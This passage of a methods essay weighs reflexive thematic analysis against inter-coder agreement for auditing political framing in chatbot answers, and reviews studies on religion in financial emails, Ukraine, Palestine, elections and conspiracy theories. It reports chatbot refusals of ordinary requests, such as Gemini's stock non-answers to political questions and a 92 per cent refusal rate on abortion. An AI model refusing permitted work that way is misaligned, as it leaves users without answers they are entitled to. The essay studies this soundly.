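Braun and Clarke hold that readers produce a text's meaning from their own knowledge and standpoint, rather than finding it fixed in the text. One of the invented immigration answers discussed earlier included the sentence "Each of these claims has some force". One analyst might code it as fairness towards migrants and another as a refusal to judge. On this view, no further fact about the sentence would show that either analyst had coded it accurately. In their University of Auckland guidance, Braun and Clarke conclude that because there is no single accurate coding, there is no reason to measure how close two coders come to it.

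They argue that coders often agree because the coders have learned to code in the same way. Two people who spend a month with one codebook, discussing the difficult cases, will come to agree whether or not the codebook is any good. This worry is older than reflexive thematic analysis. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, quotes Muskens's 1980 warning about coders who lose their mature judgement and respond like a "'brainwashed' automaton", assigning the codes they think the researcher expects.

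Their remaining objection is that requiring agreement tends to fill codebooks with superficial codes, because several people can apply a code in the same way only if it requires little interpretation. In the immigration example, two coders could agree perfectly on "wages", the label that hid the difference between a research finding and a grievance. Braun and Clarke cite a study by Fornells-Ambrojo and colleagues, who asked users of a mental health service about the routine monitoring of their progress. The study measured inter-rater reliability and reported 18 themes under seven larger ones, most of which had one-word names such as "format" and "disliked". Braun and Clarke thought these were really codes, and that more analysis might have combined them into something richer.

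Braun and Clarke welcome a colleague's comments on the coding, but they expect these to make it different and not necessarily better.

### Small q, Big Q and the charge of confusion

Braun and Clarke describe the disagreement with two terms that the psychologists Louise Kidder and Michelle Fine introduced in 1987. "Small q" research, which includes coding reliability research, uses qualitative techniques, such as interviews and coding, with the assumptions of quantitative science. It assumes that the data contain a reality and that good procedure keeps the researcher from distorting it. "Big Q" research, which includes reflexive thematic analysis, uses the same techniques with a qualitative philosophy, in which knowledge depends on its context and on the person who produces it.

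Braun and Clarke object when researchers combine the two without noticing, which their colleague Nikki Hayfield calls "confused q". Typically, the researchers claim to follow Braun and Clarke, present their own subjectivity as a resource, and then report a kappa to show that it did no harm. Reviewers sometimes demand this. When Braun and Clarke submitted a paper that used their own method, an anonymous reviewer told them to discuss how they had tried "to avoid bias".

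This confusion appears in published research. McDonald and colleagues reviewed papers from two human-computer interaction conferences and found 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, 32 of which used an agreement score. One of these reported a kappa of 0.54 and explained that the figure reflected a codebook that was "meaningful (objective) but not too restrictive (allowed subjectivity)", reasoning that could be used to defend almost any score.

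But a study is incoherent only if it uses an agreement score for a purpose that its own philosophy rules out. Terry and Hayfield (2025), in *Reflexive thematic analysis and men's embodiment following injury or illness*, describe coders who seek agreement as trying to reach objective truth about the data, whereas a reflexive team uses its members' different interpretations. The charge of incoherence holds if the researcher's aim is objective truth, but not if the researcher accepts that readings differ and wants to know how many readers share this one.

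Terry and Hayfield also say that sorting thematic analysis into schools helps "reduce the answerability of one school to another". This helps a doctoral student whose examiner expects a kappa, but it is less useful to an auditor, because the regulators and developers who read an audit belong to none of these schools and can reasonably ask for the kind of evidence they need.

### What the defenders of agreement reply

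Like Braun and Clarke, Krippendorff rejects the idea that a text carries its meaning within it, independently of its readers. His article on the reliability of qualitative text analysis calls this idea "a major epistemological mistake", but draws the opposite conclusion from theirs. Because readers supply the meaning, analysts cannot treat their own categories as self-evident. They have to ask whether other readers would arrive at similar ones, and tell the users of their findings their coding criteria.

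For an audit, variation between readings is a better reason to measure inter-coder agreement than to dismiss it. If every text had one plain meaning, a competent analyst could report it. Because readings vary, anyone who relies on an audit needs to know whether it reflects one person's reading or one that most people would share. Braun and Clarke have shown that agreement cannot prove accuracy, but it can still be evidence about how people read a text.

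The point about training depends on how the coders learned their codes. Halpin distinguishes agreement within the team that wrote a codebook from agreement among people who did not write it, and argues that a score for the first kind alone risks "creating the illusion of rigor". Hayes and Krippendorff set similar conditions. Coders must work independently from common instructions, on a roughly random sample of the material, and should be the kind of people another researcher could find elsewhere. If outside coders agree under these conditions, they do so because of shared training, as Braun and Clarke say. But that training is a written document, which anyone who doubts the result can give to other outside coders.

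Many published scores don't meet this standard. Halpin notes that teams often meet to resolve their differences, and that one coder may then give way to a more senior colleague or trade concessions. Readers can learn little from an agreement score calculated after such a meeting. According to Halpin, O'Connor and Joffe's 2020 guidelines do not advise researchers on how to work through these disagreements or document them. Halpin's later article, *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, calls for teams to be more open about how they structure and justify their coding.

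The objection about shallow codes is partly right. *Developing Shared Ways of Seeing Data* (2023) describes a team that struggled to reach high agreement on a long project, then developed a method for consistently making interpretations that require a lot of inference. So coders can agree on more than surface features. But the team did so by building a shared way of seeing the data, which an outsider with only the codebook might not acquire.

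An auditor can sometimes turn a latent code into an explicit rule. For example, "harm as a grievance" could become "the answer links lower pay or higher rents to people who are said to mind them". This rule would include "some worry about their wages and rents" and exclude "some find losses for workers without qualifications". But it would lose the analyst's further idea that worrying gives people a say in the decision in the first passage. Whether that loss matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude.

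McDonald and colleagues take a middle position. They list cases in which agreement scores are unnecessary or harmful. For example, if codes are only a step towards themes, coders may mean different things by the same label, and that difference can be worth keeping. A score also makes little sense for a single researcher with years of experience in a setting. But they suggest that when several people apply codes, a score may matter more the more interpretation the codes require. Braun and Clarke would say nearly the opposite. For an audit, McDonald and colleagues are more persuasive, because a hostile reader will attack the codes that depend heavily on interpretation.

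The warning that pressure for agreement can harm an analysis by pushing out minority perspectives also applies to political audits. Suppose four coders with similar politics find an answer balanced and a fifth, with different politics, finds it slanted. Replacing the fifth coder with someone who agrees with the other four would raise alpha but make the audit worse. An auditor should recruit coders with different politics and report where they disagree, even though this will probably lower alpha.

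Some recent proposals try to keep both the reliability score and the discussion between coders. *A theoretical framework of consensus in qualitative coding* (2026) argues that a single score overlooks the discussion and reflexivity that produce agreement. *Eight ways to get a grip on intercoder reliability using qualitative-based measures* argues that researchers can develop a qualitative form of intercoder reliability. An audit could follow this advice by publishing the disputed answers and each coder's reasons alongside the score.

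### What a comparison between models needs

Auditors often want to say that one model uses a frame more than another. Take the two coders who applied the same code to 60 and 50 of the same 100 answers. Suppose they had instead divided the work, with the first coder reading only Model A's answers and the second only Model B's. Even if the two models wrote indistinguishable answers, the audit would report a gap of about ten percentage points, caused entirely by the difference between the coders.

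This problem arises even if there is no correct way to code, because the comparison only needs the same reasonable standard for both models. Braun and Clarke's point about accuracy therefore does not resolve it, and the shared training they describe is exactly what the comparison requires. Only their point about shallow codes still applies. It identifies a drawback of using one standard, since some of the most interesting readings may be too hard to apply uniformly.

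Researchers who count codes tend to accept this. McDonald and colleagues see "a strong argument" for agreement scores when findings depend on frequencies, and think they may also be useful when researchers compare how common two topics are. *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions*, a guide to analysing how doctors and patients talk, calls consistent coding "imperative" when researchers turn qualitative data into numbers or compare groups. In its procedure, two or more people code a random sample of at least a tenth of the material. They first check whether they picked out the same passages as relevant, then whether they sorted those passages the same way.

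Braun and Clarke criticise reporting theme frequencies, and they could answer that a reflexive analyst doesn't count themes. But comparisons in words have the same requirement. The statement "only Model A presents disagreement as missing information" implies that the analyst looked just as hard for that theme in Model B's answers and would have recognised it there.

A single analyst can sometimes code uniformly. The analyst could settle the definition of a code, mix the two models' answers in random order, hide which model wrote each, and code them all. Coding a sample again some weeks later, a check Krippendorff calls stability, would show whether the analyst's standard had drifted. These steps would support the claim that the models differ on this analyst's reading, but the auditor would need more coders to claim that other people would see the difference too.

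A good agreement score is not enough either. In this invented example, two coders each read 100 answers from both models and decide whether one code applies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply the code | 48 | 46 |
| Only the first coder applies it | 2 | 12 |
| Only the second coder applies it | 2 | 2 |
| Neither applies it | 48 | 40 |
| First coder's total | 50 | 58 |
| Second coder's total | 50 | 48 |

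Over all 200 answers, kappa and alpha are both 0.82, which passes the customary threshold. But the first coder finds the frame more often in Model B than in the other model, by eight percentage points, while the second finds it slightly less often in Model B. The coders therefore agree on most answers but disagree about which model uses the frame more, which is the result that matters to readers. Something in Model B's style leads the first coder to see the frame where the second does not, and pooling the two models' answers hides this.

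Auditors who compare models should therefore report agreement separately for each model, and say whether each coder's ratings lead to the same comparison. Even these checks won't reveal a bias that the coders share. If both recognise Model A's style and expect it to be evasive, they may agree closely and both be unfair to it. Hiding the models' names helps only a little when the style is recognisable. The same caution applies to language models used as graders, which may agree because their training was similar.

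### The quality criteria Braun and Clarke offer instead

Instead of agreement scores, Braun and Clarke offer journal editors and reviewers a list of twenty questions. Thirteen concern the choice and explanation of the method. A reviewer should ask whether the researchers say which type of thematic analysis they used and why, whether it suits the research question and the data, and whether they keep to it. The researchers should also state their theoretical assumptions, even in an inductive analysis, and "own their perspectives", at least briefly.

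One of these questions is whether the researchers describe what they actually did rather than a generic procedure. OpenAI's two-sentence account of looking for recurring patterns in its models' responses would not meet that standard. OpenAI doesn't present this work as a thematic analysis, but a reader could reasonably ask the same question of any audit.

The other seven questions concern the analysis itself. Reviewers should check that they can tell what the themes are, and that the themes do more than summarise topics or the questions put to participants. They should look for signs of weak work, such as too many or too few themes, overlapping themes, and extracts that don't support the researchers' claims about them. In applied research, they should ask whether the themes could lead to action. One question is a warning against treating generalisability as if it meant only statistical inference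 from a sample to a population.

Braun and Clarke also ask journals to allow qualitative papers more pages. They want the extracts and the discussion of method in the main text, where readers will see them, not in an online appendix.

These questions would improve most audits of framing. They would expose an auditor who presented "economic effects" as a theme or claimed to find a grievance in a passage that reports a study. The check on extracts is particularly useful because it lets a reader disagree with a specific interpretation.

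But a reviewer using the twenty questions will judge mainly whether the report is clear, consistent and candid. The analyst chooses which extracts appear in the report, and the questions don't cover whether the reviewer can see the rest of the data, whether the analyst searched for model answers that contradict a theme, or whether somebody with different politics would have built similar themes. A partisan auditor who writes well and states their views honestly could pass. Halpin's list of ways to establish trustworthiness includes negative case analysis, in which researchers look for cases that don't fit their interpretation, and an audit could add this and remain fully reflexive. Testing whether other readers would build similar themes requires giving the same model answers to several analysts.

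Braun and Clarke's twelfth question lists codebooks, multiple independent coders and agreement scores as signs of confusion in a study that claims to be reflexive. An auditor who also wants to report a kappa can avoid this criticism by completing the reflexive analysis first, then presenting any coding from a fixed codebook as a separate study with its own standards.

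## What have qualitative studies of model answers found?

No published study appears to have applied reflexive thematic analysis, as Braun and Clarke describe it, to model answers on contested political questions, though an unpublished thesis or obscure conference paper may have. The closest documented use concerns religion in financial advice. Several other studies have closely examined political answers using different methods, and their results give an auditor some idea of what to expect.

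### Religion in financial advice

Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, had three chatbots write short emails from a financial adviser to a client explaining the importance of investing in global stocks, buying a house or buying life insurance. The prompts described the adviser and the client as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion, which made 16 pairings. Three researchers each put all 48 prompts to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which produced 432 emails. Two researchers did this in May 2025 and the third about a month later.

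The subject isn't political, but the design suits the study of framing unusually well. Every prompt asked for an email in favour of the purchase, so the stance was fixed and the chatbots could vary only in how they justified it.

The researchers first sorted the emails by rules they had agreed in advance. They treated terms such as "halal", "stewardship" and "dharma" as explicit religious language, and vaguer phrases about values or blessings as implicit. Explicit language appeared in 83 per cent of Gemini's emails, 73 per cent of ChatGPT's and 72 per cent of Grok's. The emails contained no religious language when the prompt gave neither person a religion. When the prompt gave only the adviser a religion, the chatbots still brought that religion into the emails in 21 of the 27 combinations of religion, purchase and chatbot.

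Khan and colleagues call all of this religious bias. That label seems harsh for an email between two Muslims, since a user who mentions both people's religion may well want it to matter. The label is more convincing for the clients whose religion nobody had mentioned.

For the second part of the study, the researchers name reflexive thematic analysis as their method. They read all the emails, ChatGPT helped to generate semantic and latent codes, and the researchers reviewed the codes and made the final decisions. They then grouped eight codes into five themes:

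| Theme | Emails | Codes, with the number of emails for each |
|---|---|---|
| Religious framing | 374 | faith-driven framing (337), religious reference (247), religious greeting (90), quotation from scripture (58) |
| Technical framing | 320 | financial rationality (320) |
| Communication style | 242 | formal tone (242) |
| Cultural signalling | 232 | culturally specific term (232) |
| Neutral | 3 | none detected (3) |

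The emails with religious framing used faith to present a purchase as a duty. One ChatGPT email about life insurance described planning ahead as "part of fulfilling our duty to family and community". Under cultural signalling, the researchers found that the chatbots used Islamic terms such as "halal" more often and more fluently than Hindu ones such as "Grihastha", the householder's stage of life. The chatbots were also more deferential to Muslim and Hindu clients ("you may wish to consider") than to Christian clients and those with no stated religion ("you should"). Emails about stocks tended to use technical language, while emails about life insurance tended to use religious language.

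### Did the financial study follow the method?

Khan and colleagues broadly follow the six phases. They cite Braun and Clarke's 2006 paper, which predates the word "reflexive" in the method's name. But four of their five themes would fail Braun and Clarke's tests, because each is a single code under a new name, with the same count.

Religious framing is the exception, since it is built around one idea, that faith makes a financial decision a moral one. Technical framing collects every email that uses terms like "risk" and "diversification", which makes it a domain summary. Communication style includes both deference and assertion, and it concerns how the emails are phrased, which Braun and Clarke leave to other methods. The "neutral" theme is a leftover category of three Gemini emails to which no code applied.

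The counts are also a problem. Braun and Clarke object to reporting themes as frequencies, but researchers who do so still have to count consistently. Of the 242 emails with a formal tone, 134 came from Grok and 107 from ChatGPT. That leaves one for Gemini, which is hard to believe because Gemini wrote 144 emails in the voice of a financial adviser. Religious framing covers 374 emails in total but only 124 in the breakdown by type of purchase. The counts for the other large themes also fall to roughly a third, so the breakdown may cover only a third of the emails, but the paper doesn't explain this.

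The paper also reports that pairings of people with different identities produced more of every theme. But 12 of the 16 pairings were of that kind, so their raw counts would be higher even if the pairing made no difference. The paper mentions no adjustment for this.

ChatGPT had written a third of the emails, so it was helping to code its own work alongside that of two competitors. Its part in the coding also raises a less simple, general dispute about whether a language model can interpret at all.

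The study departs most from the method in how the researchers treat their own role. Although the subject is religion, they don't state their religious backgrounds or views, or discuss how these might have affected what they noticed. They also list their interpretive judgement as a limitation and suggest that a larger panel of coders could improve reliability, whereas Braun and Clarke regard that judgement as the main resource of the analysis.

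Other researchers have met this standard when studying people. For *To Police or to Guide* (2026), three researchers interviewed computer science instructors about their policies on generative AI. They documented their analysis in detail "in lieu of reporting inter-rater reliability" and included a statement of their own positions. One of their codes, "fraying student-instructor relationships", expresses an idea about the interviews and not just a topic.

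Like Khan and colleagues, *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) uses the name loosely. It studies mental health chatbots modelled on their own users, and describes its analysis of chat logs as an adaptation of the reflexive method. Its lead author took the codes from the study's quantitative measures, believability and engagement, and stopped when new data yielded no significant new codes. That stopping rule makes sense if the data contain a fixed set of codes, an assumption Braun and Clarke have opposed for years.

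*Who's Asking?* (2025) used ordinary thematic analysis and named its method more accurately. It analysed 2,000 pairs of factual questions and answers to find out why a chatbot's accuracy changed when users described themselves. One author labelled examples, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 then extracted codes from the whole set. The researchers chose pairs where accuracy differed, so the codes describe those cases and not the model's answers in general.

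The main experimental result of Khan and colleagues holds despite these criticisms because it comes from comparing prompts. Religious language appeared when the prompt mentioned religion and was absent when it didn't. The criticisms apply to the themes and to the idea that this study shows how reflexive analysis performs on model answers.

### The war in Ukraine

In a qualitative content analysis, *"The architect of the invasion" vs. "a symbol of resilience"* (2026), Roman and colleagues studied how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude described the Russia–Ukraine war in November 2024. The chatbots mostly matched American and European news organisations in emphasis, tone and moral judgement, presenting Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as its victim. The match was even closer when prompts specified a Russian or Ukrainian identity. This is surprising in the Russian case, because Törnberg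 and Schimmel found that models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. The chatbots also had trouble putting Russian government propaganda in context.

The comparison with news coverage is useful because its frames are familiar. But a match doesn't show that the frame is biased. An answer that calls Russia the aggressor may resemble Western reporting because both describe the invasion correctly.

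The language of the prompt can also change the frame. In a test for the Kyiv Independent, the Chinese model DeepSeek identified Russia as the aggressor in every English and Ukrainian answer. In Russian, it called Ukraine's EuroMaidan Revolution a "coup" and described the invasion as a "special military operation" to protect the people of Donbas. Those answers changed the problem, its cause and the moral judgement, which an audit conducted only in English would have missed. Policy Genome put seven questions to six chatbots and also found that answers varied with the language (Euronews, 2026).

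Chatbots also differ on the remedy, or how the war in Ukraine could end. In July 2026 the website Russia Matters compared five chatbots' answers to nine questions. Claude and the Russian assistant Alice described a peace based on negotiation, security guarantees for Ukraine and compromises over territory and NATO. Mistral called a peaceful solution the only viable one and included Ukrainian neutrality in it, while DeepSeek treated a military victory as possible. The comparison was small and informal, so it is more useful as a source of ideas for an audit than as evidence about the models.

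### Two verdicts on ChatGPT and Palestine

Two studies on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict reached opposite conclusions about ChatGPT, but they examined different things. In *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict*, Attia (2026) tested whether Gemini and ChatGPT would fulfill 13 requests for three-line captions on subjects such as starvation among Palestinian children and Western media coverage. Each request had a second version without the words that identified the conflict. Attia worked alone, ran every prompt once per model between May and July 2024, and coded mainly whether the chatbot wrote the caption or refused.

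According to Attia's tables, Gemini refused 7 of the 13 original requests and ChatGPT refused 4. Gemini refused none of the neutralised versions, and ChatGPT refused one. In the text, however, Attia reports that Gemini refused all 13 originals and ChatGPT refused only one, so the gap between the chatbots on the original requests is either three refusals or twelve. The published article also doesn't identify which ChatGPT model Attia tested, and still contains the placeholder "specify version".

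The prompts in each pair also differed in more than names. Many of the originals accuse Israel of something, and removing the name of the accused makes the request milder. Attia describes one prompt, which compares childhood in Gaza and Tel Aviv, as fully neutral, although it refers to "the stolen land". Gemini may have been reacting to allegations against a named party rather than to the subject of Palestine. None of the 13 requests makes a similar allegation against the Palestinian side, so the test can't show which side a model favours. Attia would have needed counterfactual prompt pairs that swapped the two sides to show that.

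Attia concludes that ChatGPT is neutral, partly because it wrote nearly all the captions it was asked for. But writing a one-sided caption on request shows only that a chatbot follows instructions.

In *The political economy of AI*, King, Abbas and Jegić (2026) used content and frequency analysis to examine ChatGPT's answers in English and Arabic, and found an anti-Palestinian bias in both. Much of their evidence is that ChatGPT left out historical and legal context, Palestinians' human rights, their status as refugees and their right of return. They interpret this as a digital form of Orientalism, the Western tradition of depicting the East as inferior. They also argue that the answers reproduced narratives that deny the Nakba, the mass displacement of Palestinians around 1948.

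Both studies' observations could be accurate, since a chatbot can write almost any caption a user dictates and still leave out refugees when it describes the conflict in its own words. The second observation matters more for an audit of framing because it concerns what users get when they haven't specified the frame.

King and colleagues write openly from a pro-Palestinian position, so readers can take it into account, but the position also influences which omissions they list. An analyst with other sympathies might have looked for mentions of hostages or rocket attacks and found those missing. Checking the same answers against both lists would show whether the omissions favour one side or whether short answers leave out most things.

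### Elections and conspiracy theories

A study of "frames" can measure something close to stance. In *The Impact of the Generative Artificial Intelligence Application "ChatGPT"*, Petukhov, Kaminchenko and colleagues (2026) put 41 queries about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris to ChatGPT before the 2024 election and received 3,503 words, or about 85 per answer. They identified two main frames, "effective politician" and "ineffective politician", and found the first more often in texts about Harris. These frames are the two ends of one scale from good to bad, so they show which candidate ChatGPT described more favourably, but little about what it said the country's problems were or who had caused them.

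*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful coding of any of the political studies. In November 2024 the team collected about 630 answers on nine conspiracy theories from seven chatbot versions. They wrote as a "casually curious" user and asked both neutral questions and leading ones, such as why the CIA had killed John F. Kennedy. Three researchers developed a codebook of ten categories, partly from their expectations and partly from the answers. They revised it after a first round of coding, and two of them then coded everything again.

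The two coders then compared their work on a tenth of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha exceeded 0.80 for seven of the ten categories, although the article reports eight. It was only 0.65 for disapproval of the user's question and highest, at 0.95, for "bothsidesing", which means presenting a conspiracy theory as the equal of an authoritative account. Judging whether two accounts receive equal treatment takes interpretation, so the high agreement on this category is evidence that coders can agree on more than superficial codes. But these two coders had worked on the codebook together, and outsiders might have agreed less.

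Most chatbots described the theory, labelled it a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. Grok was the main exception, especially in its "Fun Mode". In one answer about the 9/11 attacks, Grok stated that it had debunked the inside-job theory and then listed websites that promote it. Gemini gave a stock reply instead of answering 36 questions, particularly political ones. Leading questions made little difference. The chatbots countered the theory in 78 per cent of answers to leading questions and 73 per cent of answers to neutral ones.

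When asked about the Kennedy assassination, by contrast, all the chatbots tended to be non-committal and to entertain several possibilities. FitzGerald and colleagues list the Kennedy theories among those that have been comprehensively debunked, but they also suggest that the pattern reflects "genuinely open questions" about the case, and they later criticise the chatbots' safeguards as lax. A two-sided answer to a contested question is a fault only if the facts are settled, so an auditor has to decide whether they are before calling the answer falsely balanced.

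### Claimed and actual methods

Of the studies that address framing in model answers, only the financial one is presented as reflexive. The others mostly describe their methods accurately, though Attia's title refers to framing while the tables record only whether the chatbots complied.

| Study | Material | Method it names | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 432 emails from three chatbots | reflexive thematic analysis | eight codes, generated with ChatGPT's help and counted |
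| Roman and colleagues | answers from four chatbots | qualitative content analysis | emphasis, tone and moral judgement |
| Attia | 52 responses from two chatbots | comparison of paired prompts | compliance or refusal, with comments on wording |
| King and colleagues | ChatGPT answers in two languages | content and frequency analysis | biased language and omissions |
| Petukhov and colleagues | 41 ChatGPT queries | quantitative content analysis and frame analysis | two opposite frames |
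| FitzGerald and colleagues | about 630 answers from seven chatbot versions | qualitative coding with a codebook | ten categories, with agreement scores |

### What a stance score would have missed

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a recent stance audit, reports how often each model refused on each topic and a slope that summarises its stance scores. On abortion, Claude refused 92 per cent of the time and GPT 7 per cent. DeepSeek's slope on abortion was 1.53 when the analysis included only genuine answers, and 0.36 when it also counted refusals as a score of 5. These numbers make models easy to compare and show how much the results depend on the treatment of refusals, but they don't describe the text of any answer.

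Close reading revealed differences that such numbers can't capture. The clearest example is the financial emails. They all recommended the purchase, so their stance scores would have been identical, but some clients received an argument about risk and return and others an appeal to religious duty. Khan and colleagues also observe that emails to Muslim clients tended to omit the secular investment options. In those cases the frame narrowed the range of remedies, which could affect what a client does with the money.

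The order of an answer can matter too. FitzGerald and colleagues discuss a ChatGPT answer on the Kennedy assassination that mentioned the CIA in its first sentence, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald. It later said there was no concrete evidence of CIA involvement, so a stance grader would probably have recorded the answer as rejecting the theory. The researchers thought the opening would still encourage a suspicious reader to doubt the official account. They didn't test this on readers, but an auditor would want to know about the opening.

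Some answers also do not say who is responsible. Attia reports that Gemini sometimes replaced the parties to the conflict with general humanitarian language. A caption that describes children going hungry without saying who caused it includes the problem element of Entman's definition of framing but omits the cause. The coding scheme included a category for such cases, but Attia's tables have no entry for them, so it is unclear how common they were.

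### Claims about training data

Several of these studies also attribute the frames to the models' training data, but their evidence for this is weak. Khan and colleagues infer from the fluent Islamic vocabulary that the models were exposed to more writing on Islamic finance. This may be true, but a well-informed human adviser would also have more to say about halal investments than about Hindu ones, because Islamic law has specific rules about interest and a large industry sells products that comply with them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed outputs and not the training process, yet they repeatedly describe the patterns as built into the training data.

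One of their own results fits that explanation poorly. The emails collected about a month later contained slightly less religious language, by 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference is only weakly significant and could be chance. If it is real, a change to the product is a more likely cause than a change in the models' original training text.

Attia gives two incompatible explanations for Gemini's refusal to write the caption about starving children. Attia first writes that the refusal "confirms that Gemini's training data is biased", then a few lines later that it is best read as a matter of policy. The responses don't show which explanation is right, because a filter that blocks certain words, an instruction in the system prompt, post-training and the original training text could all produce the same refusal.

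Petukhov and colleagues treat ChatGPT as an aggregator of online material and suggest that its answers can support cautious conclusions about trends in the world's media. That inference is sound only if post-training doesn't change the political content of the answers, but comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that it does.

Researchers would need evidence from outside the answers to support a claim about training data. They could compare a model before and after post-training, as Sakhawat and colleagues did with Llama, or search the training text for the frame if the developer has published that text. The resemblance to Western news that Roman and colleagues found is a reason to search the training text, but it can't show that the models learned the frame from news.

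The answers occasionally contain evidence of their cause. Gemini's refusals in the conspiracy study came in three nearly identical wordings, one of which included a note that Google was still working on how the chatbot discussed elections and politics. Freshly generated text would normally vary more, so FitzGerald and colleagues have good grounds for concluding that Google had designed Gemini to avoid the subject. They also suggest that companies guard most carefully against racist output because a scandal would cost them money. This is plausible, but establishing it would require evidence from inside the companies.

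## Whose meaning is being interpreted when no person is speaking?

When Khan and colleagues found fluent Islamic vocabulary in chatbots' emails, they looked for its source in the training data. Readers of human writing usually look for a person who meant it. Braun and Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis for writing of that kind. Without such a person, some kinds of interpretation no longer apply, while others are hardly affected.

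### Reading for experience

Braun and Clarke, in *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, distinguish experiential from critical analysis by how each treats language. An experiential analyst treats language as reflecting people's own realities. *How Do Persons Who Inject Drugs Experience Care From Nurses* used this approach to "give voice to the participants". Those patients were describing care they had received in hospital, so an analysis that misrepresented their experience would have failed.

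Model answers can resemble a person's own account. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 explaining why humans crave sugar. The answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", although Claude has neither.

Marks and colleagues explain such slips by proposing that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this account, the Assistant sometimes talks like a human because many of the characters in the training text are human. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this explanation is. If it is roughly right, an experiential analyst could try to study either the Assistant or the people whose writing the model learned from.

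A study of the Assistant's experience, like a study of a fictional character's, would describe a portrayal. The people who wrote the training text did have experiences, but an answer is poor evidence of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. A sentence about tenants' fear of eviction may well derive from what real tenants wrote, but the answer doesn't show which tenants or how many, so a researcher who wants to know about tenants' lives would do better to ask them.

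Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have experiences of any kind. An auditor of political framing doesn't need to settle this, because no chatbot has had the relevant experiences, such as waiting at a border or being outbid for a flat.

### Reading for assumptions

Critical analysts depend less on a speaker because they study what a text takes for granted. The University of Auckland guidance mentions Farvid and Braun's study of how the magazines *Cleo* and *Cosmo* portrayed male and female sexuality. Readers can dispute such an analysis by going back to the magazines, without asking the journalists what they meant.

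If a chatbot's answer about immigration refers to "our wages" and "our communities", an experiential analyst would wrongly take the speaker to be a member of the community. A critical analyst would observe that the answer addresses its reader as a citizen and places migrants outside "us", which is true whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

Some linguists would object that a language model's answer contains no meaning of its own to analyse. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to achieve. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn this relation.

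In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply followed similar-looking messages in the past. The islander may find the reply meaningful, but only by assuming an intention behind it.

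Bender and Koller's argument has proved a poor forecast of what language models could do. They prompted GPT-2, a 2019 model, with a question about how to fend off a bear with sticks, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots answer such questions sensibly, and post-training gives them more to learn from than raw text.

An auditor could accept the whole argument and still read critically. Bender and Koller distinguish a speaker's intent from conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context where people use it. The sentence "some worry about their wages" has a conventional meaning in English whatever produced it, and an auditor can base many semantic codes on that meaning alone.

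Latent codes need more care. When people read "Each of these claims has some force", many will infer that no claim is decisive, partly because they assume that a writer chose those words for a reason. If there was no such writer, the analyst can't treat the inference as evidence of an intention. But readers still make it, so the analyst can report it as a conclusion the text leads them to draw.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests describing a chatbot as playing a character. The character can appear to have beliefs and aims, but the system that produces it has none, and has no "true authentic voice" to uncover. An auditor can then write that the assistant declines to judge, much as a critic writes that Hamlet hesitates. On this account, a provocative prompt that gets a model to praise a dictator shows that the model can produce a character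 who praises dictators, rather than exposing the model's real politics.

Critical analysts often draw conclusions about a culture from the magazines and advertisements it produces. Editors print what they expect people to buy, so an assumption that keeps appearing in magazines is some evidence of what their readers accept. The same inference is much weaker for a chatbot, whose answers depend on text from many places, on post-training and on the user's prompt. If a hundred answers assume that immigration is an economic question, an analyst can report that users receive this framing, but can't conclude from them that any particular public shares it.

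### Does a model have a political outlook of its own?

An analyst can use the rest of an interview to interpret an ambiguous remark, because the same person said all of it. An auditor can use one model answer to interpret another only if the model has something like a stable outlook.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology solely as a pattern in the positions it expresses, much as political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from votes. They tested 43 models and found that many looked moderate only because strong positions on different topics cancelled out. One model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

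Many voters are inconsistent too, but discomfort with contradiction, political allies and concern for their reputation put some pressure on them to reconcile their views. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that models face none of these pressures, and conclude that a model has a family of response patterns that depend on the role and instructions in the prompt, rather than a single hidden ideology.

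Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, also found that results depend on how researchers ask the questions. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, format and other features. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, the language and the answer format all moved the scores considerably. The smallest models scored near the centre, but this may not indicate moderation, because in this design a model that guessed at random or always chose the first option would also average out there.

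Other results suggest more stability. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that prompting changed some stances but not others. No technique they tried changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. Grok-3-mini was the most persistent of the models they tested, and Mistral-7B was the least.

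Evidence also suggests that post-training produces a recognisable character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can identify their own writing, while models without post-training cannot. It concludes that if a model has a "self" at all, it is the Assistant character. Models can drift away from this character, however. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes Llama 3.3 70B doing so while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress.

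These findings are compatible if post-training makes one character likely but not certain. An auditor can reasonably describe patterns in how a model answers direct questions in English under stated settings, but the evidence does not support attributing them to a general outlook.

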